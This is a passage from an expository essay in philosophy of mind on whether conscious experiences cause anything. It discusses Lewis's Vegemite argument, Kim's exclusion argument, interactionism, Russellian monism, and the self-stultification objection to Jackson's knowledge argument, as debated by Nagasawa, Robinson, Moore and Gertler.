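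Papineau also tried to explain why so many people still feel that pain must be more than brain activity. Our concept of how red looks contains a kind of faint copy of red, but our concepts of neurons in the visual system contain no such copy. Thoughts using these concepts feel so different that they seem to be about different things, even when they are about the same thing. On this account, Mary gets a new concept of something she already knew about. Jackson could not accept this kind of reply, even as a physicalist.

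### Vegemite and quarks

An argument by David Lewis threatens interactionists as well as epiphenomenalists. He gave an early version of his views in a talk in Melbourne in July 1981, the year before Jackson published the story of Mary. *What Experience Teaches* (Lewis 1988), which came out of that talk, defends the ability reply.

In a postscript to *Mad Pain and Martian Pain*, Lewis put the case for qualia as their defenders would, using the example of Vegemite, an Australian yeast spread. However much you learn about the chemistry of Vegemite and the nerves in the tongue, you will not know how it tastes until you try it. So trying it apparently gives you another kind of information, which Lewis called phenomenal information.

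Lewis argued that two tastes that Vegemite might have, V1 and V2, would fit all the same physical facts if a different law connected each with the brain. His argument does not rely on closure, so it applies even to someone who believes that tastes affect neurons in ways that violate the laws of physics. Lewis thought that epiphenomenalism was false, so he concluded that there is no phenomenal information.

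In *Epiphenomenalism, laws, and properties* (1993), Denis Robinson applied the same reasoning to quarks. Suppose a quark has some property I1 in itself, apart from how it affects other particles, and that it might have had I2 instead. Physics describes only how quarks relate to other things, and different laws could connect either property with the same relations. By Lewis's reasoning, it makes no physical difference which property quarks have, and the inner nature of everything physical would be as inert as Jackson's qualia.

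Someone who finds this absurd could deny that quarks have an inner nature, or look for a relevant difference between quarks and tastes, but it is easier to doubt the argument. It changes the taste and the law together, so each change hides the effect of the other. If the taste changed from V1 to V2 while the law stayed the same, the effect on the brain might well be different. Similarly, a different key would have opened a door if the locksmith had fitted a different lock, but that doesn't show that the shape of the first key played no part in opening the door.

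So an interactionist can still claim that tastes have effects. But the argument does show that nobody could discover from a person's brain or behaviour whether the taste was V1 or V2. People in a world with V2 and the matching law would describe Vegemite in exactly the words we use.

### Kim's exclusion argument and the subset reply

Some physicalists say that pain is a brain event. But that event has many properties, and one can still ask whether its being a pain affects what it causes.

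Suppose two people believe that the shop shuts at six. Their brains almost certainly store this belief in different patterns of neurons. If both have the same mental property, believing that the shop shuts at six, and their neural properties differ, then the mental property cannot be identical with either of the neural ones. Philosophers say that the different patterns realise the same belief. Kim argued over many years that this is enough to bring epiphenomenalism back:

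1. When one of them sets off for the shop, the neural pattern, together with the rest of the nervous system, is sufficient to move their legs.
2. The property of having the belief is not identical with any neural property.
3. Actions do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes.
4. So the property of having the belief does nothing to move their legs.

This argument applies to anyone who accepts causal closure and distinguishes mental properties from physical ones, including many people who consider themselves physicalists. It does not assume immaterial souls or inert qualia.

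Sydney Shoemaker replied in 2007 that a mental property's powers are a subset of the powers of whatever realises it. Each of the two neural patterns can do things that the other can't, such as producing a particular reading on a scanner. But both can combine with the belief that it is ten to six to produce the belief that it is time to leave. The powers of the belief that the patterns realise are the ones that every such pattern has in common. The belief therefore doesn't compete with either pattern as a cause, just as part of a team doesn't compete with the whole team.

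Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon shows why this idea is attractive. A pigeon that has learnt to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet tile. The tile's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, but its being red was clearly relevant too. Redness is arguably the better explanation, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson tile.

Kim objected in 2010 that the subset view assumes what it should prove, that M has any powers. The objection has some force, but a comparison by Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober suggests that Kim's own demand is unreasonable. Mice with long tails have offspring with long tails. An experimenter can test whether the parents' tails are a cause by cutting them off and leaving the genes alone, and the offspring's tails are just as long. Nobody can remove a belief and leave its realiser in place, because a brain that keeps the realiser keeps the belief.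 So it makes no sense to ask what the belief contributes beyond what the realiser does.

This works well for beliefs, which are fairly easy to explain by what they do, but it is harder to apply to pain. To say that pain's powers are a subset of some neural pattern's powers, one has to suppose that the pattern could not occur without the pain, and nobody understands why it could not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a physicalist who merely asserts this connection explains a wince in the same way as an epiphenomenalist, by mentioning neurons alone. Pain could still have effects, though. If pain is the neural pattern, it has the pattern's effects even if nobody understands the connection.

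### Interactionism

Interactionists hold that pain is not physical but still affects the brain, so they don't have to explain how pain could be physical. Descartes tried to explain to Elisabeth of Bohemia how the mind moves the body by comparing the mind to heaviness, which draws a stone to the ground without pushing against its surface. She replied that this did not help her understand how something immaterial could move a body.

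Kim later sharpened the worry into the pairing problem. Suppose two people fire identical guns at the same moment and two targets fall. We can tell which shot hit which target by tracing a path through space from each gun. But if two souls decide at the same moment to raise an arm and two arms go up, no path connects either soul with either arm, because souls have no location. It is then unclear why each soul moved its own arm and not the other. This is a good objection to Descartes, but it has less force against a property dualist, who thinks that a pain is a non-physical property of a particular brain and can say that it acts on that brain.

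The best-known interactionists of the twentieth century were the philosopher Karl Popper and the neurophysiologist John Eccles, who co-wrote *The Self and Its Brain* (1977). Popper divided reality into three worlds: physical things, minds, and the products of thought, such as theories and stories. He held that the products of thought change the physical world through minds. For example, a theory of flight led to aircraft only because people understood it. Eccles looked for the place in the brain where a mind might act, and later suggested, with the physicist Friedrich Beck, that the mind alters the probability that a nerve ending will release its chemical signal. Both men also appealed to natural selection to support their view.

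Ole Koksvik's thesis *In Defence of Interactionism* argues that interactionism has a decisive advantage over epiphenomenalism for anyone who already accepts dualism about experience. Its first reason is that epiphenomenalism conflicts so thoroughly with deeply held intuitions. Interactionism also removes the conflict in Jackson's position, because it allows the redness to affect what Mary says.

### What it costs to reject closure

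Interactionists hold this view by rejecting causal closure. Howell (2014), in *The Russellian Monist's Problems with Mental Causation*, considers that an enormous drawback. He argues that if pain makes neurons fire, neuroscientists are wrong about what makes them fire. Neurons obey biochemical laws, so many claims in biology and chemistry would also be false, and then many in physics. He compares this to making room for God by holding that God directly causes everything that happens.

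Interactionists need not reject most of known physics. They can say that the known laws are correct wherever there is no consciousness, and that something further operates in conscious brains. Physicists similarly kept what they knew about gravity when they discovered the nuclear forces. Discovering such an influence in the brain would be astonishing, but it would leave most of chemistry intact.

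The main evidence against any such influence is the long record of special forces that scientists proposed and later gave up. People often add that a non-physical mind would violate the conservation of energy, since it would have to put energy into the brain to change anything. Interactionists answer that the mind might redistribute the brain's energy without adding any, or that energy is conserved only in a system that nothing outside affects. The second answer is hard to fault, because whether something outside physics affects the brain is the point in dispute. Conservation is therefore not much of an independent argument.

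Physiologists can explain in great detail how the movement of charged atoms through a neuron's membrane makes it fire. They have learnt this mostly from animals and isolated cells, and nobody has traced every physical cause of a human decision. But human neurons seem to be the same sort of thing, so an interactionist has to hope that they behave differently in just the circumstances where this is hardest to check. David Lewis's first published paper defended materialism, according to Stoljar's *Lewis on Materialism and Experience*. Lewis nevertheless called interactionist dualism "a worthy opponent, daring to face empirical refutation", though he expected the progress of physical explanation to make it incredible.

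Several interactionists have looked to quantum mechanics for a way the mind could act on the brain, because it gives only probabilities for many events. If the mind leaves those probabilities unchanged, it is hard to see how it influences what a person does. If it changes them, as Eccles and Beck proposed, it violates causal closure, which covers probabilities too. Another difficulty is that delicate quantum states in the brain would, by the physicist Max Tegmark's calculation, break down in less than a trillionth of a second, while neurons take about a thousandth of a second to fire.

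Another proposal is that consciousness affects the physical world through its role in quantum measurement. Quantum theory describes a particle as being in a combination of several states, but anyone who measures it finds only one. On some interpretations, the combination collapses into a single state, and physicists disagree about what causes this. If consciousness does, it has physical effects without contradicting any established law. Chalmers found it ironic that philosophers reject interactionism because they think it conflicts with physics, while physicists reject the idea that consciousness causes collapse largely because it is dualistic.

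In 2022 Chalmers and Kelvin McQueen worked out the idea and found that simple versions fail. If consciousness could never be in a combination of states, constant collapses would freeze it in place, and nobody would ever wake up. More complicated versions, in which collapse happens gradually, fit the existing evidence, and experiments with quantum computers could in principle test them. Chalmers and McQueen consider this a research programme worth pursuing but do not claim that it is true. Other recent dualists are more committed. Brandon Rickabaugh and J. P. Moreland defended the immaterial soul at length in *The Substance of Consciousness* (2023).

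Even if the proposal is right, it gives feelings less influence than most people want them to have. Consciousness would cause a definite outcome, but the standard rules would still give the odds of each one. The pain of a burn would not make the hand any more likely to move towards the cold tap.

In *The Conscious Mind* Chalmers raised a more general doubt about interactionism. Suppose researchers discovered exactly how pain affects neurons. They could describe those effects, and when they occur, without mentioning that pain hurts. One could then imagine something that had the same effects but involved no feeling, so the feeling would again seem to do nothing. He later came to think an interactionist could reply that the feeling is the inner nature of whatever causes the effects. Russellian monists say something similar about the whole of physics.

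### Russellian monism

Physicists describe an electron's charge by what the electron does, which is to repel other electrons and attract protons. They describe protons the same way, by what they do to other things. Russell thought that physics gives the equations for how things change but not the nature of the things that change.

Most Russellian monists infer that something further must underlie these dispositions, just as the arrangement of a glass's molecules underlies its fragility. They call these underlying properties quiddities and think consciousness consists at least partly of them. Some hold that quiddities are very simple experiences, so that even an electron has a trace of feeling. Others hold that quiddities are not experiences themselves but form experiences when they combine in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces similar ideas to Leibniz, who argued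 against Descartes that a material thing must be more than its extension in space.

The theory appeals largely because of how it handles the conflict in Jackson's paper. On this view, Mary's lectures taught her what matter does but not what it is in itself, so she still had something to learn. The redness she discovers consists of the same properties that give particles their charge and mass, and without those properties the particles in her brain could not do anything. Experience therefore plays a part in every physical cause. Closure still holds, because every movement of her mouth has a sufficient cause of the kind physicists describe.

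The best-known difficulty is the combination problem. If each of the enormous number of particles in a brain has a speck of feeling, how do these specks add up to one person looking at a blue sky? James had already pointed out that a collection of subjects does not seem to require a further subject that has all their experiences together. One reply is that an experience may have parts that we overlook in introspection, just as a mouthful of soup can taste simple even though its flavour is a mixture of salty, sour and umami. But this does not explain how particles could supply those parts.

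William Robinson's 2018 objection begins from the fact that no sensation is always present, while the particles in our brains keep their charge and mass whatever we are experiencing. So no particle's quality can, by itself, be an itch. An itch must somehow result from a great many particles in a certain arrangement. Even if each particle acts as it does because of its own inner quality, it doesn't follow that the itch does anything. The particles would move the hand towards the mosquito bite by doing what particles always do, and the itch would accompany their activity, much as epiphenomenalists say it does. Robinson concluded that the theory does not clearly give sensations any more of a causal role than epiphenomenalism does.

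Defenders reply that the same reasoning would imply that a brick can't break a window, since the brick's atoms are enough to break it. We reject that conclusion because a brick is nothing more than its atoms in a certain arrangement. However, although we can see how atoms that hold one another in place make a rigid brick, nobody can see how an itch results from the inner natures of particles. Until somebody solves this combination problem, Robinson's comparison with epiphenomenalism seems fair.

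### Whether the feeling itself does the work

Howell applies the objection one level further down, where the theory looked safest. Suppose that the quiddity underlying negative charge is phenomenal redness, R. Redness is only a stand-in, since an electron's feelings, if it has any, are presumably nothing like ours. In another possible world, phenomenal greenness, G, underlies negative charge. In a third, some electrons have R and others have G, but the laws treat the two alike, so all the electrons behave the same way. Howell argues that how the electrons feel cannot be what the two sorts have in common, because they feel different. How electrons feel is therefore not why they repel one another. The feeling belongs to a cause but contributes nothing as a feeling, just as the meaning of the word the soprano sang contributed nothing to the effect of her singing.

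Alter and Coleman, in *Russellian Monism and Mental Causation*, reply that a cause need not be the only thing that could produce its effect. Perhaps G could have underlain negative charge under different laws of nature, but it doesn't follow that R contributes nothing under the actual ones. If the claim is instead that R and G could change places under the same laws, they think a Russellian monist should simply deny it.

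The example of the key and the lock suggested this same answer to Lewis's argument about Vegemite, and it works equally well here. The answer is still disappointing, because most of us think that pain makes people withdraw their hands because it is unpleasant, and that pleasure could not have had the same effect. If any quality could have underlain any disposition, then unpleasantness has no special connection with withdrawal, even though it has effects. Some Russellian monists therefore hold that a quality's nature determines what it can do, so that nothing could feel like pain and yet attract people. Feelings would then have the role we ordinarily suppose they have, but nobody has shown that this view is true of the qualities of electrons.

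Chan accepts that Russellian monism is not a form of epiphenomenalism but argues that it still faces the paradox of phenomenal judgment. In a world whose particles behaved exactly like ours but whose quiddities had nothing to do with experience, people would talk about consciousness exactly as we do, like Chalmers's zombie twin. Their quiddities would support their particles' behavior just as well as our quiddities support ours. So the fact that quiddities support our brains' activity doesn't show that our brains can detect what the quiddities are like. Chan, who credits a discussion with Jackson for this point, adds that the same can be said of any physical object, since quiddities also support a chair and the brain of a philosopher who denies that there are qualia.

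One could answer that the imaginary world has different laws, and that people can know things they would have been wrong about under different laws. Even so, the Russellian monist has more to explain than an ordinary physicalist. When someone says that an itch is getting worse, the qualities that make up the itch may well have helped cause the words, but Russellian monism still lacks an account of how the brain came to produce words that fit how the itch feels.

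## Whether a person can know about experiences that cause nothing

When someone says that an itch is getting worse, an epiphenomenalist has to hold that the itch did nothing to produce the words, which makes it hard to see how the words could express knowledge of the itch. Philosophers call this the self-stultification objection, because epiphenomenalists who cannot know about experiences cannot know that their own theory is true. A Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article revised in 2023 calls it the most powerful reason for rejecting epiphenomenalism.

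William Robinson has been answering the objection since the 1980s. Strøm-Hansen (2021), in *Epiphenomenalism and Knowledge*, a defence of Robinson, takes over his statement of it, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A report of an experience expresses knowledge only if the experience helped to cause the report.
2. According to epiphenomenalism, experiences never help to cause reports.
3. So, according to epiphenomenalism, no report of an experience expresses knowledge.

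The second line only restates the theory, so epiphenomenalists have to reject the first. Much of their case depends on whether they can. Their evidence that the brain produces pain is that people with injuries report being in pain, and they also need Mary to know that she has learned something when she leaves her room.

### Three versions of the charge against Jackson

Jackson's critics turned this into what Nagasawa calls the inconsistency objection, which is that nobody can consistently accept both the knowledge argument and epiphenomenalism. The objection leaves open which of the two to give up. In their 1996 textbook, Jackson and Braddon-Mitchell described it as the most powerful reply to the knowledge argument. Three philosophers arrived at it independently, and their versions differ despite the shared conclusion.

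In *The Knowledge Argument Against the Knowledge Argument*, Michael Watkins (1989; cited as Walton in the Stanford Encyclopedia) argued that if qualia have no effects, Mary's beliefs and memories would be the same even if there were no qualia. Her experience therefore cannot justify her belief about it. He concluded that Mary gains a new and possibly true belief when she leaves her room, but no new knowledge.

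Stjernberg relied on the idea that knowledge and perception are causal notions. Seeing a tomato, for instance, partly consists in being affected by it. He did not insist that the causal link be physical, and he did not claim that his argument was conclusive. He also considered two apparent exceptions, since people know things about the future, which has not yet affected them, and about numbers, which never will. He replied that we will eventually be in causal contact with future events, and that contact with us is not essential to numbers, whereas qualia are nothing apart from someone's having them.

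His reply about the future is weak, because an astronomer can know the date of an eclipse that nobody now alive will see. His reply about numbers is better, but it also suggests a response for the epiphenomenalist. If having a quale is a kind of contact with it, perhaps we can know about it without a causal link. Stjernberg thought this would make our relation to qualia so unlike any other that little of interest would remain of the original idea. Later epiphenomenalists have nevertheless given this response.

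In *An Inconsistency in the Knowledge Argument*, Neil Campbell (2003) asked why anyone believes that Mary learns something. He argued that Jackson's remark about "ho, hum" persuades us only because we assume that her new experience changes her behavior. Jackson's case that qualia are non-physical would then depend on their having effects, while his case that they have no effects depends on their being non-physical. Campbell concluded that Jackson could show at most that qualia are non-physical.

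### Sally, Tom and three causal conditions

Nagasawa's quickest reply is that Jackson allowed qualia to affect other mental states. For most of his paper, however, Nagasawa gives up this advantage and supposes that qualia affect nothing at all. He argues that Watkins, Stjernberg and Campbell still need a causal condition on knowledge, and he looks for one that is both true and strong enough to exclude Mary. He considers three:

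1. You know a fact only if that fact helped to cause your belief in it.
2. You know a fact only if there is some causal connection between the fact and your belief, which may be a common cause.
3. You know what an experience is like only if that experience helped to cause your belief about it.

Alvin Goldman, who proposed a causal theory of knowledge in 1967, described a case that gives some support to the requirement that the fact itself be a cause of the belief. Someone believes, correctly and with good reason, that there is a vase in front of her, but she sees only a hologram of the vase, which blocks the real one from view. She does not seem to know that the vase is there, plausibly because the vase did not cause her belief.

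Mary could not know about her inert redness if this requirement held for all knowledge, but another of Goldman's cases shows that it does not. On Sunday Tom tells Sally that he will go downtown on Monday. Sally has good reason to think he is reliable, so she believes him, and he goes. If people ever know anything about the future, Sally knew on Sunday that Tom would go. But his trip on Monday cannot have caused a belief she already held on Sunday.

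Goldman therefore allowed a common cause to be enough for knowledge. Tom's intention led to his trip and, through what he told Sally, to her belief about it. This change correctly counts Sally as knowing about the trip, but it no longer rules out Mary's knowing about the redness, because her brain state causes both the redness and her belief about it. Nagasawa's diagrams of the two cases have the same shape.

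One might object that the two cases differ, because Sally has often seen people do what they said they would do, whereas Mary has never had a colour experience and so has never observed one accompanying a certain brain state. Nagasawa answers that Sally needs this background only because she is making a prediction, and that Goldman's revised condition requires just a causal connection.

That is true, but the revised condition requires little. Suppose a gust of wind rattles a man's window and blows down his neighbour's fence, and the man superstitiously believes that every rattle means a fence has fallen. His belief and the fallen fence have a common cause, but he does not know that the fence is down. Mary may satisfy the same condition and still know nothing about her experience. Nagasawa has removed a reason to deny that she knows about it, but has not yet given a reason to think that she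 does.

The remaining condition applies only to knowledge of what experiences are like, so Sally is not a counterexample to it. Nagasawa objects that nobody has given an independent argument for this condition. Causal theories fail for knowledge of the future, and most philosophers, including Goldman, have abandoned them for knowledge in general. It would be odd if a causal theory happened to be true of knowledge of experiences. Assuming the condition just to show that Jackson is inconsistent would beg the question.

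As an alternative, Nagasawa proposes that an experience is part of the knowledge of it, much as Chalmers holds that a belief about an experience contains that experience. A house and someone's knowledge of the house are separate things, so something has to connect them, but nothing similar has to connect a piece of knowledge with one of its own parts. Nagasawa does not go as far as the view he finds in Keith Hossack, that being in a conscious state and knowing about it are the same thing. That view would also make a causal connection unnecessary, but a baby can be in pain without knowing anything, an adult can be too excited to notice a pain, and someone who expects an itch can mistake a pain for one.

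Nagasawa's proposal is hypothetical, as he says, but two claims are consistent if there is a coherent way for both to be true, and he has described one. The charge of inconsistency therefore fails insofar as it depends on a causal theory of knowledge. In *Epiphenomenalism and the Causal Theory of Knowing*, Arıkan Sandıkcıoğlu (2020) reaches the same conclusion without giving up causal theories, arguing that Mary can know about her experience if it reliably shares a cause with her belief. The superstitious man's beliefs about fences lack this reliability.

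### Whether Mary's behaviour is the evidence

Campbell (2012), in *Reply to Nagasawa on the Inconsistency Objection to the Knowledge Argument*, conceded that this defence might succeed against two versions of the objection, but maintained that his own was unaffected. That seems right, because his version concerns the evidence that Mary has learned anything and does not require a theory of what she can know. If her experience causes nothing, she would have gasped at the tomato in the same way without it, so her gasp seems to give no reason to think she has learned anything.

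Jackson's defenders deny that this makes his position inconsistent. They can point out that evidence for something need not be an effect of it. A falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm, and Mary's gasp could be evidence of a brain state that also produces the experience of redness. This is a fair reply for someone who already believes in laws linking brain states to non-physical qualia. But Jackson told the story to persuade people who do not believe in such laws, so he cannot assume them to explain why the story is convincing.

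A better answer is that people believe Mary learns something because they know from their own case what seeing red is like and cannot see how a lecture could have told them, not because she gasps. Suppose that an illness has left Mary unable to move or speak, and that someone wheels her out of the room and puts a tomato in front of her. She gives no sign of noticing it, yet it is as natural as before to think that she now finds out what red is like. Campbell's objection is a good reason to leave out the remark about "ho, hum", which the knowledge argument does not need. But the argument does depend on people knowing about their own experiences, so the self-stultification objection still needs an answer.

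### Robinson's common-cause defence

Robinson thinks the causal requirement on reports seems plausible because something like it is true of perception. You cannot know by looking that there is a penguin in the bathtub unless the penguin helped to cause your belief. But knowledge of one's own pain may work differently, and Robinson supports this by comparing two pictures. In the one-way picture, the brain event P1 causes both the pain M and the next brain event P2. In the interactionist picture, P1 causes M, and M causes P2. In both, P2 causes P3, which leads the person to say "I am in terrible pain".

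Critics of epiphenomenalism accept that, in the interactionist picture, P3 conveys knowledge of the pain. Even there, however, M produces P3 only indirectly, through P2, and nobody could tell by examining P3 whether it resulted from the pain or only from the pain's cause. Robinson's explanation is that P3 conveys this knowledge because it would not be occurring unless M had just occurred.

In the epiphenomenalist picture, too, P3 would not occur without M, because P3 occurs only if P1 has occurred, and P1 always produces M. Robinson accepts that only an interactionist can say that M indirectly caused P3. But he thinks this causal link matters only because it ensures that P3 would not occur without M, and a common cause ensures the same thing.

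Watkins claims that our beliefs would be the same without qualia, but Watkins and Robinson imagine the absence of the pain in different ways. Robinson keeps the laws of nature fixed, so the pain can be missing only if P1 is missing, and then P3 will be missing too. Watkins needs the laws to vary, so that P1 occurs but the bridging law fails, and the person feels nothing and says the same words. People ordinarily judge whether a sign is trustworthy Robinson's way. The rings of an oak show its age because oaks add one ring a year, even if in some other possible world they add rings at random.

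Robinson also argued in 2006 that the causal requirement is self-defeating. If you know about a mental event only when it causes a second one, then you need a third to know about the second, and so on without end. Strøm-Hansen rightly rejects this argument. A pain can cause a belief, and the belief can cause a report, without the person needing to know about the belief.

The Stanford Encyclopedia adds a reply based on how children learn words for sensations. A child sees ripe tomatoes while adults say "red", and the child's brain learns to link the state that tomatoes cause with the sound of the word. Later, the same kind of brain state produces both the sensation and the word. So if the brain is working normally, someone who reports a sensation of red is having whatever sensation red things normally cause in them.

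This makes such reports accurate, but Mary could have known as much before her release. With a scanner in her room, she could have watched P1 occur in a stranger's brain and concluded that the stranger was having the sensation people call red. She still would not have known what that sensation is like, and a reliable connection between the sensation and a word does not supply that knowledge. Robinson's defence shows how the report "I am in pain" can be trustworthy. That is enough to answer the self-stultification objection as he stated it, but the knowledge argument also requires that a person can know what an experience is like.

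### Grains of sand and a stopped clock

In 2012 Dwayne Moore raised three objections to Robinson's defence, which Strøm-Hansen sets out and answers. One is that sharing a cause does not make two effects relevant to each other. Moore imagines a twig that floats down a stream and knocks two grains of sand off a rock where the stream forks. One grain drifts left and stops against the bank, while the other drifts right and catches on a log. The twig set both grains moving, but what happened to one has nothing to do with what happened to the other.

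Strøm-Hansen replies that the two grains come to rest where they do only by chance, whereas a law connects the pain with the brain event that causes the report. Moore anticipated this reply and suggested adding to the story that the grain on the left stops at the bank only if the other one catches on the log. He thought the grains would still be irrelevant to each other. But with this addition, someone who knew about the arrangement could see the left grain stop and know that the other had reached the log. Robinson claims this kind of knowledge, and Moore can deny it only by insisting that knowledge requires a causal link, which is the point in dispute.

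Moore also compared Robinson's mechanism to Bertrand Russell's example of a stopped clock. Someone looks at a clock that shows 5:40 and correctly believes it is 5:40, but the clock stopped exactly a day earlier. The belief is true by luck, so it is not knowledge. In our world, the brain event that makes people report pain also causes pain. But in many other possible worlds the same event causes itchiness or jealousy, so Moore concluded that the reports are right only by luck.

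This comparison with a stopped clock fails because the clock will be wrong a minute later in the actual world, whereas reports of pain are consistently correct in the actual world if the bridging laws hold. Strøm-Hansen points out that Moore's standard would also rule out knowledge of how the planets move, since there are possible worlds with different laws of gravity.

Yetter-Chappell adds that some beliefs would remain true even if the bridging laws were different. Suppose that the brain activity that makes people feel cold made them feel hot instead. If the thought "I feel like this" contains the experience, it would then contain the feeling of heat and attribute that feeling to the thinker, so it would still be true. Luck matters only for beliefs that describe an experience further, such as that it is pleasant or that it resembles one from last week. For these beliefs, she suggests that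 sensible bridging laws might be more probable from the start, or that a benevolent God might have chosen them. She is inclined to think that how well the laws are arranged is the strongest argument for God's existence. If neither explanation is right, she says, we can count ourselves lucky.

Moore's other objection is that nobody can know that the bridging laws hold. People cannot introspect their own neurons. Even someone who watched a scan of their brain while attending to their feelings would observe only that the brain activity and the feelings occurred together on those occasions, which does not establish a law. Strøm-Hansen answers that Moore is demanding certainty, and that people can rely on their eyes without first proving that no demon is deceiving them. However, the philosopher Michael Pauen had already raised a version of the problem that is harder to dismiss.

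### Acquaintance and reference

By 2014 Robinson had spent about three decades arguing that self-knowledge is no more of a problem for epiphenomenalism than for its rivals. In *In Defence of the Self-Stultification Objection* (2014), Felipe De Brigard tried to shift the burden of proof back to Robinson with two counterarguments. De Brigard also raised a related worry about how a thought can be about a particular sensation if the sensation has no effect on it. He reasoned that reference must be causal, or at least that some law must connect the thought with what it is about.

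Epiphenomenalists do believe in such a law, but that does not fully solve the problem. The same laws connect the words "I am in pain" with both the pain and the brain event that causes it. Since the brain event also helps to produce the words, it is at least as good a candidate for what they refer to. Strøm-Hansen sees no reason why an epiphenomenalist can't say that the words refer to the pain, but does not explain why they should.

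In *Acquaintance, Parsimony, and Epiphenomenalism*, Gertler tries to answer both De Brigard and Watkins with one explanation. Like Chalmers, she holds that the redness Mary thinks about is part of her thought, so it does not need to cause her awareness of it. This relation, which Gertler calls direct acquaintance, also determines what the thought is about. Someone who holds up a coin and says "this coin" makes clear which coin they mean, which a photograph of the coin might not do.

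Yetter-Chappell goes further and argues that a causal link could not give Mary the knowledge she gains. We learn from causes and effects only how things interact, but Mary wanted to know what red is like in itself. If so, a causal theory of knowledge does not work for experiences, even if it is correct for vases and penguins. A physicalist will reply that redness may have no nature beyond its relations to other things, but someone who accepts the knowledge argument has already rejected that.

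Acquaintance also needs explaining. Joseph Levine has asked how one thing's being physically contained in another could make anyone aware of it. A coin's being inside a sealed box, for example, does not make the box aware of the coin. Gertler cites Levine when discussing physicalists who believe in acquaintance. Dualists have something to explain too, although they may seem better off because an experience, unlike a coin, is felt. Feeling a pain is not the same as knowing about it, as Nagasawa's baby shows, and no one has explained exactly how the feeling becomes knowledge.

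The physicalist David Papineau objects more generally that scientists recognise no other "causal danglers", meaning things that have causes but no effects, so epiphenomenalism would make the relation between mind and brain unique in nature. Gertler replies that scientists detect things by their effects, and so would have found no danglers even if the world were full of them. She argues that when the evidence would be the same either way, we should suspend judgement about whether such things exist rather than deny it. This is a good reply to Papineau, but it also means that acquaintance has to provide all the evidence for inert qualia, because no instrument or change in behaviour could add to it.

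An epiphenomenalist needs both acquaintance and Robinson's common cause. Acquaintance lets a person know what the pain is like, but the pain does not produce her words, so the common cause is needed to make them trustworthy. The common cause alone would not give her a grasp of what the words describe. It is strange but not contradictory that when Mary says "so this is what red is like", she knows something and what she says is true, yet her knowledge does not cause her to say it.

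It also affects how much weight to give Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's argument that belief in non-physical qualia has purely physical causes and so should not be trusted. An epiphenomenalist can answer that the evidence for redness is the redness itself, which people are acquainted with, and not their feeling of conviction. But this answer implies that nobody has ever written in defence of qualia because of that evidence.

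### Other people's experiences

The knowledge argument also requires Mary to know about other people's experiences, because what she discovers has to be true of other people too. She cannot know about their experiences of red by acquaintance, because those experiences are not part of her thought. People learn about one another's minds by observing behaviour, which is why they think that dogs have feelings and stones do not. In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, Jackson considered the objection that behaviour can be evidence of feelings only if feelings cause it, just as Man Friday's footprint was evidence of him because feet cause footprints.

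Jackson replied that reading in *The Times* that Spurs won is excellent evidence that *The Telegraph* also reported a win, although the two newspapers cover the match independently. The reader reasons from one report back to the match, and then forward to the other report. An epiphenomenalist can likewise reason from a stranger's groan back to the brain state that caused it, and then forward to the pain that the brain state also caused. Jackson admitted that the reasoning about pain is more doubtful, but he thought it no more doubtful for an epiphenomenalist than for an interactionist.

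Jackson later decided, in the *Postscript on Qualia*, that this example doesn't help the epiphenomenalist. He still accepted that one report can be evidence for another it did not cause. But he argued that readers know the two reports have a common cause only because newspapers in general have affected them, through the many copies of both that they have seen. Inert qualia have never affected anyone in this way.

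This objection works against someone who must learn from the outside that groans and pains go together. But as Gertler notes, the newspaper reply starts from the assumption that people know about their own pains. I know that I groan when I am in pain, and I can extend this to others. I need only know that the two go together, even if I wrongly believe that the pain makes me groan. So Jackson's original reply stands if acquaintance gives people knowledge of their own pains. Otherwise, they have a worse problem than how to know about other minds.

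Robinson prefers to infer other people's feelings from their causes. Human bodies are very alike, so if it hurts when someone sticks a pin in me, it probably hurts when someone sticks a pin in you. He considers this safer than inferring similar feelings from similar behaviour, because different causes can have much the same effect. For example, an actor can groan convincingly without being in pain.

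Mary is better placed than most people to use Robinson's argument. She knows in complete detail what happens in other people's brains when they look at tomatoes, and she can check that the same thing is now happening in hers. She has to generalise from her own case, but so does everyone who reasons about other minds, and nobody else has compared the brains so thoroughly. If she can know about her own experience of red, she has good reason to think that other people have been having it too. The problem of other minds is therefore not a special difficulty for epiphenomenalism.

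### Remembering what past experiences were like

These replies all assume that brain states and experiences go together in a regular way. In 2006 Pauen asked what evidence an epiphenomenalist could have for that. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports his argument, which grants that people always know what they are experiencing at the moment:

1. According to epiphenomenalists, the bridging laws are independent of the laws of physics.
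2. So there could be a world with the same physics and no bridging laws, and epiphenomenalists owe some evidence that we do not live in it.
3. Evidence for a law has to come from more than one occasion, so it depends on memories of past experiences.
4. Past experiences had no effects, so our memories would be just as they are if those experiences had been different or had never occurred.
5. So our memories are no evidence of past experiences, and we have no evidence for the laws.

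Suppose a woman remembers that her tooth hurt more yesterday than it does today. Her memory comes from a trace of yesterday's brain activity. If that activity had produced a faint tickle, or nothing at all, the trace would be the same and she would still remember a bad toothache. Her acquaintance with today's pain doesn't help, because it gives her knowledge only of that pain.

Alexander Staudacher replied in the same year by comparing the challenge to the demand for proof that one is not a brain in a vat. Few philosophers can prove this, but hardly anyone concludes that we know nothing about tables and chairs, and physicists do physics without such a proof. Staudacher suggested that epiphenomenalists may be entitled to ignore the possibility of a world without bridging laws. He added that one could raise similar doubts against interactionism.

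Robinson describes a parallel problem for physicalism. If a pain were identical with a brain property combined with a phase of the Moon, while memory depended on the brain property alone, pains would come and go over the month and nobody would remember that they had. A physicalist can never produce evidence against this possibility, but it seems unreasonable to demand any.

The comparisons show that Pauen has not found an incoherence peculiar to epiphenomenalism, but epiphenomenalists still lack a reply that some of their opponents have. A common reason for rejecting the idea that we are brains in vats is that real tables and chairs best explain why we seem to see them. Interactionists, and physicalists who take a toothache to be a brain event, can say the same about memory, because on their views yesterday's toothache is part of the reason the woman remembers it. Epiphenomenalists cannot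 say this, because on their view the toothache does not explain anything she now remembers.

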